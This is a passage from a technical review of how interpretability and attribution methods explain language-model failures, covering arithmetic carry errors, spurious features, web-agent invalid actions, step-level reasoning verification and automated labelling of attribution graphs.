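Arithmetic failures are easier to study because the right answer is certain and researchers can generate as many problems as they like. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Llama3-8B solves short problems with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, and each raises the logits of the answers that fit its pattern.

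An invented example shows how such rules can produce a wrong digit. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule adds 2.0 to every answer that ends in 8, and another adds 1.5 to every answer between 150 and 170. Then 158 and 168 tie at 3.5, while 148 gets only 2.0. To get the right answer, the model needs a third rule that favours 158. If that rule is too weak and something else favours 168, the model writes 168, which has the right last digit and roughly the right size.

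When the researchers compared 50 correct with 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more rule neurons on average, so the failures don't seem to come from having too few rules that cover the problem. The researchers concluded that the active neurons gave the right answer too little support. This fits the invented tie, but the comparison doesn't show which rule was too weak in any given failure.

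Carries are particularly difficult. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, so a carry would have to pass from one circuit to another. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries in Qwen3-4B using 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers. The model writes the sum one digit at a time from the left, so at each digit it needs the carry from columns it hasn't written yet.

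If $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the digit sums of the columns to the right, the amount flowing in from them is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. Take 114 + 231 + 352 = 697. The tens add up to 9 and the units to 7, so $\Phi$ is 0.97 at the hundreds digit and the carry is 0. Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with a noisy estimate of $\Phi$. If noise pushes 0.97 above 1, the model carries a 1 and begins its answer with 7 instead of 6. For a fractional part $\delta$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of such a slip is

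$$P(\text{wrong carry}) = Q\Big(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\Big) + Q\Big(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Wen and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ at about 0.05 for their problems. With that much noise, a value of 0.97 would go wrong about 27% of the time and a value of 0.5 almost never. The actual failures followed this pattern. Most wrong digits were off by one, and they clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. The fitted curve explained about 80% of the variation in the failure rate.

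To test for a cause, the researchers pushed the final layer's activity from its typical state for one carry towards its typical state for the next. This could change the output digit from 4 to 5, and cases near the threshold needed a smaller push. This is weaker causal evidence than it seems, because the final layer is only one step from the logits. If 4 and 5 are nearly tied at that point, a small push will change which digit the model outputs, whatever caused the near-tie.

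In a second, more informative test, Wen and colleagues trained two probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that read a quantity from the model's internal activity. One read the last digit of the column's own sum and the other read $\Phi$. When the model's digit was inconsistent with both readings, they replaced it, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. A probe trained directly on the correct digit reached 89.1%, so the improvement hardly depends on the theory about carries. But giving the procedure the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while giving it the true column sum raised it to only 90.5%, so the carry seems to be the main weak point.

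The study doesn't locate the attention heads and neurons that estimate the carry, or identify the source of the noise. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes failures on such tasks to imprecise attention when a prompt contains many similar tokens. The two accounts may be compatible, since Wen and colleagues also suggest diluted attention as one source of the noise.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading 2025 models on adding two long numbers. In many failures, the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or didn't carry from one that added up to 10. These errors, together with cases where the model misaligned the two numbers, made up 87.9% of failures for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The noise account predicts the carrying errors, but the misalignments need another explanation. The study covers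 only the models' answers, so the same mistakes could have different internal causes. *Close enough?* (2026) considers whether the noise account extends to multiplication, but leaves tests of the models' internals to future work.

Models can also compare numbers incorrectly for a reason unrelated to carries. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, its failure depended entirely on the format of the prompt, which an explanation based only on number rules would miss. Repairing the error worked on a complete submodule of a layer, but not on individual attention heads.

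### The word "keys" in GPT-2 small

In the third case, a feature that seemed to explain the failures turned out not to. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts like the earlier one about Paul and Anna (for example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). The model got 239 right (79.7%) and 61 wrong. They recorded the activity of 24,576 features at one layer for each prompt, then looked for features that were more active when the model failed.

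The top feature had an average activity of 10.28 in failures and 0.18 in successes. Its automatically generated label was about encryption and security keys. One of the eight objects used in the prompts was "the keys", so a plausible explanation was that the word activated the wrong sense of "key" and disrupted the model's tracking of who gave what to whom.

GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five random samples of prompts, its failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

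But ablating the feature didn't fix the failures, and the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. The feature also ranked first in only one of the five samples. The experiment ablated only one feature at one layer, so several features together, or an earlier layer, could still have caused the failures.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's counts allow a comparison they didn't make, between the feature and a rule that uses only the prompt's text. Both can be scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The rule "predict failure if the prompt contains *keys*" correctly identifies 42 of 61 failures and 236 of 239 successes, for an AUC of about 0.84. The feature's AUC was 0.839. Anyone who noticed the word could therefore have predicted the failures equally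 well without looking inside the model.

A classifier that used all the activity at that layer did better, with an AUC of 0.929, and one that used the top 100 features reached 0.927. Some of this advantage may also come from the wording, since failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%. A fair text baseline would include every object, name and sentence pattern.

The paper also doesn't report which words GPT-2 produced instead of the right name. It counts any first word other than that name as a failure, so the model may not have confused the two people. After "gave the keys to", a common continuation is "the", as in "the car" or "the house". If GPT-2 wrote "the", the question is why a stock phrase outweighed the name, and an attribution should compare "the" with "Mary". The published data include the model's predictions, so this would be easy to check.

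### Page elements that do not exist

In a fourth case, steering removed most of the failures without explaining them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent, which operates websites by choosing actions such as clicking or typing. The prompt listed the available actions, but in 32.6% of 2,071 steps the model chose one that wasn't on the list. Often it tried to use a plausible element, such as a search box, that the page didn't have.

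A probe predicted these failures from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along the direction of a probe trained at a slightly later point corrected 85% of the failures and made 7% of the valid actions invalid.

However, the direction has no readable meaning. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, steering lost much of its effect, so the direction depends partly on how the prompt presents the options. Features from an existing dictionary didn't help, because the ones that best separated failures from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

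Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network did little better. The best combination of strengthened attention heads and weakened MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of the failures. The relevant part of the prompt also varied, so an explanation that fits one step may be wrong for the next. For about half of the valid actions, the agent had used the same element in an earlier step and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

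### Which findings show a cause?

| Failure | Did an intervention remove it? | Does the finding extend to other prompts or models? |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's invented paper | Yes, in one natural case, with strong steering | Name recognition also matters in Gemma 2, but Qwen3-1.7B seems to have a different default |
| Wrong digits in Qwen3-4B | Partly, from 86.3% to 89.6% accuracy | Larger models make similar carry mistakes, but the mechanism there is untested |
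| GPT-2 small and "the keys" | No | The effect of the word holds in new samples, but the top feature changes |
| The web agent's missing elements | Yes, in 85% of failures | Steering weakens when the list has a different format |

An intervention can correct an output without undoing what went wrong. For example, forcing Qwen to begin with "As" turned a third of its wrong answers into refusals, but this doesn't show that a missing "As" caused the errors. So the web agent isn't necessarily the best-explained case just because interventions on it had the highest success rate.

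The Haiku study gives stronger evidence of a cause because the features have an interpretable role, and changing them in opposite directions has opposite effects. However, it uses very few prompts. A stronger test would ask the model for papers by hundreds of researchers and check whether the activity of the "known answer" features predicts which names lead to invented titles better than the researchers' fame does.

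The carry account comes closest to this kind of test because it predicts which digits are at risk. However, it identifies a quantity that the model estimates badly, but not the units that estimate it. Anyone can also make the prediction without access to the network, by calculating $\Phi$ from the digits in the prompt.

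## Can attribution explain failures that build up over many steps?

Language models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they give an answer, and an early mistake can make that answer wrong. Suppose the prompt is "Each crate holds 12 bottles. The shop has 5 crates. It sells 20 bottles. How many are left?" The right answer is 40, but the model writes "5 × 12 = 50", then "50 − 20 = 30", then "The answer is 30."

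As with the dropped minus sign in the earlier algebra example, tracing the final "30" would lead back only to the line above it, where the model subtracted correctly. The trace stops at "50" because the network generates each token in a separate run, and later runs take "50" as input, as if the user had typed it. An attribution for a later token can give "50" a share of the score, but no gradient passes through the step that selected "50".

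Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing the first wrong token, in this case "50" versus "60". This works only if someone has already found that token.

### A graph for every reasoning step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wrong step leaves a recognisable pattern in its attribution graph. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step. For each step, they built a graph at the last token by tracing back from up to ten likely next tokens, then pruned it to the most influential nodes and edges.

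The researchers reduced each of these graphs to a list of numbers and trained a classifier to predict from the list whether the step was correct, so nobody had to read the graphs. Some of the numbers measure the graph's size and the model's confidence, such as the number of features left after pruning and the probability of the top next token. Others summarise how active and influential the nodes are, and how the active features are spread over the layers. The rest measure how the nodes are connected, including the density of the connections and the length of the shortest path from the input to an output score.

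The problems were logical expressions built from "True" and "False", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the logic and arithmetic problems, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number from an earlier step, like "50 − 20 = 30".

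The table gives the AUC for classifiers trained on one task or on all three. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The last two rows give the best results without a graph.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs, trained on logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Graphs, trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Graphs, trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Graphs, trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
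| Best score from output logits | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best score from internal activity | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

A classifier trained on the right task beats every alternative the researchers tried, but none of those alternatives uses the text of the step. This is a serious omission, because the labels came from a model that was given both the text and the correct answer, and a simple program can check any line of arithmetic. So the study shows that graphs contain information about mistakes, but not that graphs are needed to find them.

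The classifier would also raise many false alarms, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones as well. In 10,000 steps, it would raise nearly 3,800 flags, of which 114 would be right. On GSM8K, it has to flag 80% of the correct steps.

Classifiers transfer poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic does worse on word problems than a simple score from the logits, even though word problems also involve arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning break down in different ways inside the network. The poor transfer could also arise because the classifier partly learns what harmless steps look like in each task. On GSM8K, for example, introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" always count as correct, so a classifier can improve its results somewhat just by distinguishing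 them from calculations, a skill that wouldn't transfer to other tasks.

### From a flagged step to a cause

A developer who saw a flag on "5 × 12 = 50" would know where to look, but not why the model wrote "50". The properties that the classifier relies on do little to explain it. Those describing the graph's wiring are the most like an explanation, but they contributed least. Removing them lowered the classifier's AUC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the properties about activity and influence lowered it to 0.88.

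Another problem is that the graph is built at the end of a step, after any mistake has been written. At the last token of "5 × 12 = 50", the graph traces what the model is about to write next. When the researchers built the graph just before the step began, the AUC fell to 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.69 on logic, but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. So part of the signal in the two artificial tasks may come from how the network processes a mistake it has already made, rather than from the computation that caused it.

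Two interventions come closer to an explanation. For the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then wrote "7 * 14 = 98" instead of adding the other 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model treated the minus sign in (-(5+(4*9))) as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model reached the correct answer, −41.

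These results show that the features affected the step. But the multiplication feature is in the last layer, so, as in the carry experiment, the change may have affected only the next token, stopping the model from starting the step with "Multiply". Once the step began with "Add", the model could have produced the rest from the text, much as Qwen's refusals followed from the word "As". A fuller explanation would include what activated the multiplication feature too early, perhaps the "7*" at the start of the expression. The researchers describe the experiments as exploratory, and two cases are too few to tell how often the same change would repair other steps or damage correct ones.

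### Passing credit back through the answer

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to get past the point where an ordinary trace stops. Their method, CAGE, takes any attribution method that can score earlier text, applies it to every part of the answer, not just the last, and combines the scores. They also call the result an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text (whole sentences in their experiments) rather than the model's internal units.

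The graph's edges may run only from earlier text to later generated text, and the weights of the edges into each generated piece must be non-negative and add up to 1. To get such weights, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum.

Suppose this gives the following weights for the bottle problem (the numbers are invented):

| Generated step | "12 bottles" | "5 crates" | "sells 20" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
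|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 5 × 12 = 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Step 2: 50 − 20 = 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Step 3: The answer is 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If we count only direct influence, "sells 20" is the only part of the prompt that matters for the answer. CAGE also counts indirect influence, by passing each step's credit back to whatever that step depended on. Step 1 receives 0.6 of step 2's credit and splits it equally between "12 bottles" and "5 crates", so each has a 0.3 share in step 2, and "sells 20" has the other 0.4. For step 3, CAGE multiplies these shares by 0.9 and adds the direct 0.1 for "sells 20". The final shares are 0.27 for "12 bottles", 0.27 for "5 crates" and 0.46 for "sells 20".

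For longer answers, CAGE adds up the direct and indirect influence of pieces of text with the same matrix sum that Ameisen and colleagues use to rank nodes in a circuit-tracing graph.

The result also gives step 1 a share of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the final answer. A developer would learn that the answer depends heavily on step 1, which is useful in a long solution. But the share could be the same if step 1 had contained the correct value, 60, because CAGE traces dependence and doesn't check whether a step is correct.

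Setting negative scores to zero loses more useful information when the answer is wrong. In the Sydney example, CAGE would erase the negative relevance of "capital", the word that favoured "Canberra". To defend the rule, Walker and Ewetz tested keeping the negative scores and skipping the rescaling. In one example the totals grew out of control and changed sign from step to step, and the measured faithfulness fell.

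They evaluated CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and counted how many of the real sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. Calculated from the published scores, the average gain was about 87% for two methods that replace pieces of text, which had the lowest scores without CAGE, but only about 6% for the two based on gradients. The test also favours CAGE somewhat, since passing credit through several steps tends to spread it more evenly.

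Another set of tests deleted prompt sentences from most to least important and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%. This evidence is more convincing because deletion changes the model's input and doesn't assume that every relevant sentence matters equally. But the tests did not examine wrong answers separately, so it is unknown whether CAGE finds the origin of a failure.

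A simpler way to check a suspected step is to change "50" to "60" and let the model continue, similar to the replacement test in Tan and colleagues' study. If the model now answers 40, the mistake in step 1 led to the wrong answer. CAGE could help choose which of a hundred steps to edit first.

### When the failure lies in an agent's plan

Agents make the problem harder because their actions change what they see next. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes surface-level from trajectory-level failures. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something incorrectly, such as a command with a missing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may be well formed, but the model decides to do the wrong thing.

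One of their examples is a request for a footballer's World Cup statistics from espn.com. The agent searches Google for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics", clicks on a result and ends up on Wikipedia. Tracing the click would show that it depended on the search results. The run probably went wrong at the search query, which doesn't mention ESPN. But the query is grammatical and has no obviously wrong token.

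The paper argues that the usual methods for finding circuits rest on three assumptions that such failures violate:

| Assumption | Why it may fail for an agent |
|---|---|
| A few positions or components are responsible | The decision may depend on many parts of a long input |
| Two runs can differ in one controlled way | After one different action, the pages and the history differ too |
| The outcome depends only on the model | A website can change, so the same computation may succeed one day and fail the next |

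Their evidence comes from the web agent that chose nonexistent page elements. In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search field labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such field. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid action.

The researchers also multiplied the model's intermediate vectors by the unembedding matrix, as if each were the final one. In failed steps, layers 21 to 27 favoured generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", whereas in valid steps they settled on words from the page. This suggests a partial explanation that a person can understand: the model was heading for a typical website action regardless of what the page offered.

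Interventions showed that the list of available actions mattered far more than the task description, but they did not show which property of the list led to the failure. Amplifying single MLP layers in valid steps produced failures, but often of a different kind, such as a meaningless string ending in a long row of zeros. The researchers also tried to create matched pairs of runs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

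Aghzal and colleagues count invented elements as trajectory-level failures because the wrong word reflects an unsuitable strategy. Their best evidence is the probe that predicted many failures before the model wrote anything. But by the end of the prompt, the model has already read the page and the list of actions, so the failure could arise within a single step. Comparing the failure rate on the first step, when the agent has no history, with the rate on later steps would help show whether these failures build up. In a later version of the study, Aghzal and colleagues still list failures that compound over long runs as a special challenge of agents, which the ESPN case illustrates better than invented elements do.

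Editing an early step and continuing from there is also harder in a web agent's task than in a maths problem, because the website has to return to its earlier state. This is easy in a simulation but may be impossible after a real purchase.

### Attribution compared with execution logs

An agent's log records its actions, their results and any reasoning it wrote down. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared attribution with diagnosis based on these logs. They used 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent, and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench, with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 was given each log but not the run's outcome, and it flagged violations in six categories, such as choosing an unsuitable tool or losing track of the task's current state.

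On TAU-bench, losing track of the state had the strongest link with failure. For example, an airline agent might keep working from an outdated booking until it takes an action it can't undo. GPT-5 flagged this problem in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the flag succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Flags for incorrect tool use were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a real mistake in the log may not be what made a run fail.

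These percentages correspond to only 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although another table in the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. With six categories and so few runs, chance could account for part of the difference. On AssistantBench, 48% of the failures had a flag for choosing the wrong tool and none of the successes did, but this means little because only two runs succeeded.

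Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags. They ranked the flags using SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The top three were acting against the user's intent, losing track of the state and incorrect tool use. They conclude that attribution can show which kinds of violation matter on average but not what went wrong in a particular run, which the logs can show.

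This conclusion is much too broad for the experiment. SHAP received only six yes-or-no values that GPT-5 had already extracted from the log, so it could hardly find anything more specific than the log contained. SHAP also explained the small prediction model rather than the agent. The study never traced an action back to the agent's input or internal units, so it provides no evidence about how well LRP or circuit tracing would do.

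It also doesn't show that the log-based diagnoses were right, since there was no independent record of what caused each failure. Logs still have strong practical advantages. They cover the whole run, they exist for closed models, and a language model can read them to look for the faulty step. A sensible approach would be to find a suspicious step in the log, then use attribution only on that step to investigate which parts of the input led to the action.

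### Context length and cost

Tracing even a single step can take a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 H200 graphics processors and describe their method as needing orders of magnitude more compute than the alternatives. Each of their graphs could contain at most 4,096 features, which is the number active for a single token (128 in each of Llama's 32 layers). For a solution of 200 tokens, the graph therefore leaves out at least 99.5% of the active features.

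CAGE needs no transcoders, but it requires an attribution for every part of the answer. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens after a prompt as long as those in GAIA2, a token-level version needs a separate attribution for each generated token, which produces a table of well over 12 million scores. Integrated gradients with 20 points per attribution, as in Walker and Ewetz's experiments, would take 20,000 backward passes. Scoring sentences instead of tokens makes the table smaller, but the gradient methods still compute token scores first and then average them. Averaging can also hide a single wrong number in a sentence.

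Newer methods need less computation but give up some detail. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which computes attribution for a whole span of output at once and traces it back through intermediate text for a limited number of steps. If the limit is too low, FlashTrace will miss an early mistake that affected the answer through a long chain of intermediate steps.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how masking parts of the context would change the probability of a fixed response. Its scores can be positive or negative, so they can show which words made the response less likely. The extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. In tests that hide a relevant passage in a long text, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant material than FlashTrace. Finding a planted passage is easier to score than finding the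 origin of a failed run, where the right answer may be unknown.

None of this helps with a closed model, because its users can't compute gradients. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore uses the gradients of an open model that processes the same record. An auditor asks a specific question, such as how a failure spread from one action to the next, and uses the gradients to decide which parts of the record to examine. This may be a good way to search a long log, but the gradients describe the open model rather than the one that failed.

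## How is the reading of attribution graphs automated?

An attribution graph is a set of numbers that someone has to interpret. For the Dallas question, a person first reads the texts on which each unit is most active and writes down what the unit seems to respond to. They then group the units into supernodes, describe the steps from the prompt to the answer, and test that description with interventions.

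*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports that an experienced analyst needs about two hours to read the attribution graph for a single prompt. At that rate, reading the graphs for the 196 usable benchmark failures described earlier would take nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

Most automated systems take over only the describing and the grouping. People still read the labelled graph and decide what to test.

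### ADAG: grouping units by what they do

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to do both steps, starting with the grouping. Researchers usually interpret a neuron using texts on which it is highly active and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence misses influence over longer distances. When they sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. So the texts may show where a neuron is active without showing which earlier words made it active.

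ADAG therefore traces every neuron in both directions, using the RelP backward rules. For a neuron with activity $a$ on a given prompt, it computes two lists, which together form the neuron's attribution profile:

$$\text{input}_i = \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}(j)}{\partial a}$$

The first list shows how much of the neuron's activity came from each prompt token $i$, whose starting vector is $\mathbf{x}_i$. The second shows how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token $j$.

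Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. ADAG measures each similarity by the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" and have an input similarity of 0.9. One mainly raises the logit of "Austin" and the other mainly raises that of "Oklahoma", so their output similarity is low, at 0.1. The harmonic mean of the two similarities is 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so the neurons will probably end up in different groups. If the second neuron lowered the logit of "Austin" instead, the output similarity would be negative and $S$ would be zero. Separating such neurons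 is useful for interventions, because the effects of switching both off would partly cancel out.

ADAG averages $S$ over all the prompts in which both neurons appear in the graph, then applies spectral clustering. This method treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and calculates a few coordinates for each neuron, so that strongly linked neurons are close together. The standard k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into a fixed number of groups. A person still has to choose that number, which was 64 for a set of questions about state capitals.

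With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when Arora and colleagues ran k-means directly on the combined lists. The groups were also much more even in size than those from direct k-means. However, they were not sharply separated, and many neurons could probably have gone into a neighbouring group. The silhouette score, which compares how close neurons are to their own group and to the nearest other one, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

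### Writing and scoring the descriptions

ADAG uses pairs of language models to describe the groups. An "explainer" reads prompts with the words that activated the group marked, and writes a description. A "simulator" receives the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts how strongly each word activated the group. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A second pair does the same for the tokens that the group promotes or suppresses.

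The simulator makes predictions on the same prompts that the explainer read, so a high score shows that the description summarises those prompts well, but not that it would hold for new ones.

To compare ADAG's descriptions with a person's, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas question. An expert annotator and the explainer received the same information, and the simulator scored both:

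| Description of | Human annotator | Language model, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The words that activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| The tokens the group promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The explainer wrote 20 descriptions for each group, and only the highest-scoring one counted. The annotator had no such selection, so the comparison favours the explainer. In a separate test on input descriptions, going from 5 to 20 candidates raised the scores substantially, so the annotator could be better on input even though the two tied. The explainer's lead on output is larger and more consistent, with higher scores for seven of the eight groups and a tie on the other, but selection may account for part of it too. The results also cover only one question and one annotator.

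In the last step, a larger model condenses the two descriptions of each group into a label of one to three words. The labels are often much clearer than the descriptions. For a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the input description mentions Dallas but also "hard drinks", "visited" and "Virginia Beach". The larger model normally received example texts as well, so it may have found the theme in those. The same group can also have different labels. One group appears in the published tables as both "western state capitals" and "Montana capitals".

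### Switching the groups off

Interventions are a better test of the labels. For the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that suppresses the names of southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Of the 25 groups tested, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or higher when switched off.

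Arora and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other questions, and the model appears to fail naturally on one of them. When the question was about a city in Georgia, the model's top answer was "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". This is the third kind of break described earlier, in which the model reaches the right state but not its capital.

| Group switched off | Dallas | City in California | City in Georgia |
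|---|---|---|---|
| A group with little effect | Austin, about 96% | Sacramento, about 93% | Georgia, about 63%; Atlanta, about 34% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
| "State name bias" | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6%; Georgia, 34.0% |

Switching off the "state name bias" group made "Atlanta" the model's top prediction, as the label would suggest, so an automatically built and labelled group pointed to a plausible cause of the failure. But the same change made the model less sure of "Sacramento", which it had already predicted correctly. "Georgia" might also have been the start of a longer, correct answer, such as "Georgia's capital is Atlanta".

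Other labels are misleading. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, one group is labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", but switching it off reduced the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas question from nearly 100% to 1%. The group evidently matters for capitals in general, and a developer who relied on the label would have ignored the group.

Accurate labels may not be enough to explain an answer either. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems and sorted the neurons into 256 groups, with labels such as "sums near 42". For 18 + 24, neither switching off nor doubling any single group changed the model's answer. We would expect this if the model adds numbers with many overlapping rules, as the earlier work on arithmetic suggests. An explanation would have to describe how the groups combine, which ADAG leaves to the reader.

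### Harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. An earlier study had found the prompt and tested 150 variants of it, whose rates of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%. ADAG traced all the variants and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched each group off or doubled it, sampled 50 answers to the original prompt, and had a language model judge whether each answer was harmful and whether it was coherent.

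Two groups had especially large effects:

| Change to the model | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% |
| First group switched off | 88% | 21% |
| First group doubled | 20% | 7% |
| Second group switched off | 12% | 7% |
| Second group doubled | 90% | 13% |

The first group seems to protect against harmful answers, and the second seems to encourage them. The evidence is fairly strong because opposite changes had opposite effects. The variants of the prompt also fit this explanation, since harmful answers were rarer when the first group had more influence and more common when the second did. However, the changes that produced the largest increases also damaged the model somewhat. In both cases the two percentages add up to more than 100%, so some answers apparently counted as both harmful and incoherent.

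The earlier study reported a rate of 5.5% for the same prompt, compared with 28% here. Arora and colleagues used a different judging model with different instructions, so the two rates aren't comparable. All the figures in the table come from the same judge, so its rows can still be compared with each other.

The results for the other groups show that labels and correlations can mislead when used alone. Switching off the group labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful answers to zero, even though its label and its greater influence on variants with fewer harmful answers both suggest that it makes the model safer. The group whose influence correlated most strongly with harmful answers (0.74) had no clear direction of effect, because the rate of harmful answers rose both when the researchers switched it off (46%) and when they doubled it (42%).

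### Asking a language model to do the grouping

ADAG needs a set of related prompts to compare neurons. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method that works on a single graph. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature based on five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally renames, merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585.

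They compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs for Gemma-2 2B. In one test, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group with a given description. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made groups, 81% for automatic groups of a similar size and 22% for random groups. In the other test, it had to pick out the texts that activated a group's features, and it scored about 82% for both human-made and automatic groups.

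Both tests measure whether the members of a group share an easily described theme. A model that sorts features by their descriptions will tend to produce such groups. A person may instead group features by role, as Anthropic's analysts did with the three "Digital" features that mattered only because the word starts with a D. The pipeline can't easily do this because it ignores each feature's layer, position and connections in the graph. On arithmetic questions, Patel and colleagues found the pipeline's labels too coarse to show the known structure.

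The pipeline works much better on two-step questions like the Dallas one. The researchers wrote 100 of these, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group of features for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline failed to group them. In the last one, the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

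GPT-5 mini also received the question and the three most likely answers. Its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so the question and answers alone could have led it to name a "Texas" group. The instructions restrict it to naming groups from the descriptions, but a better safeguard would be to pair the same question with features from a different one and check that it no longer produces a "Texas" group.

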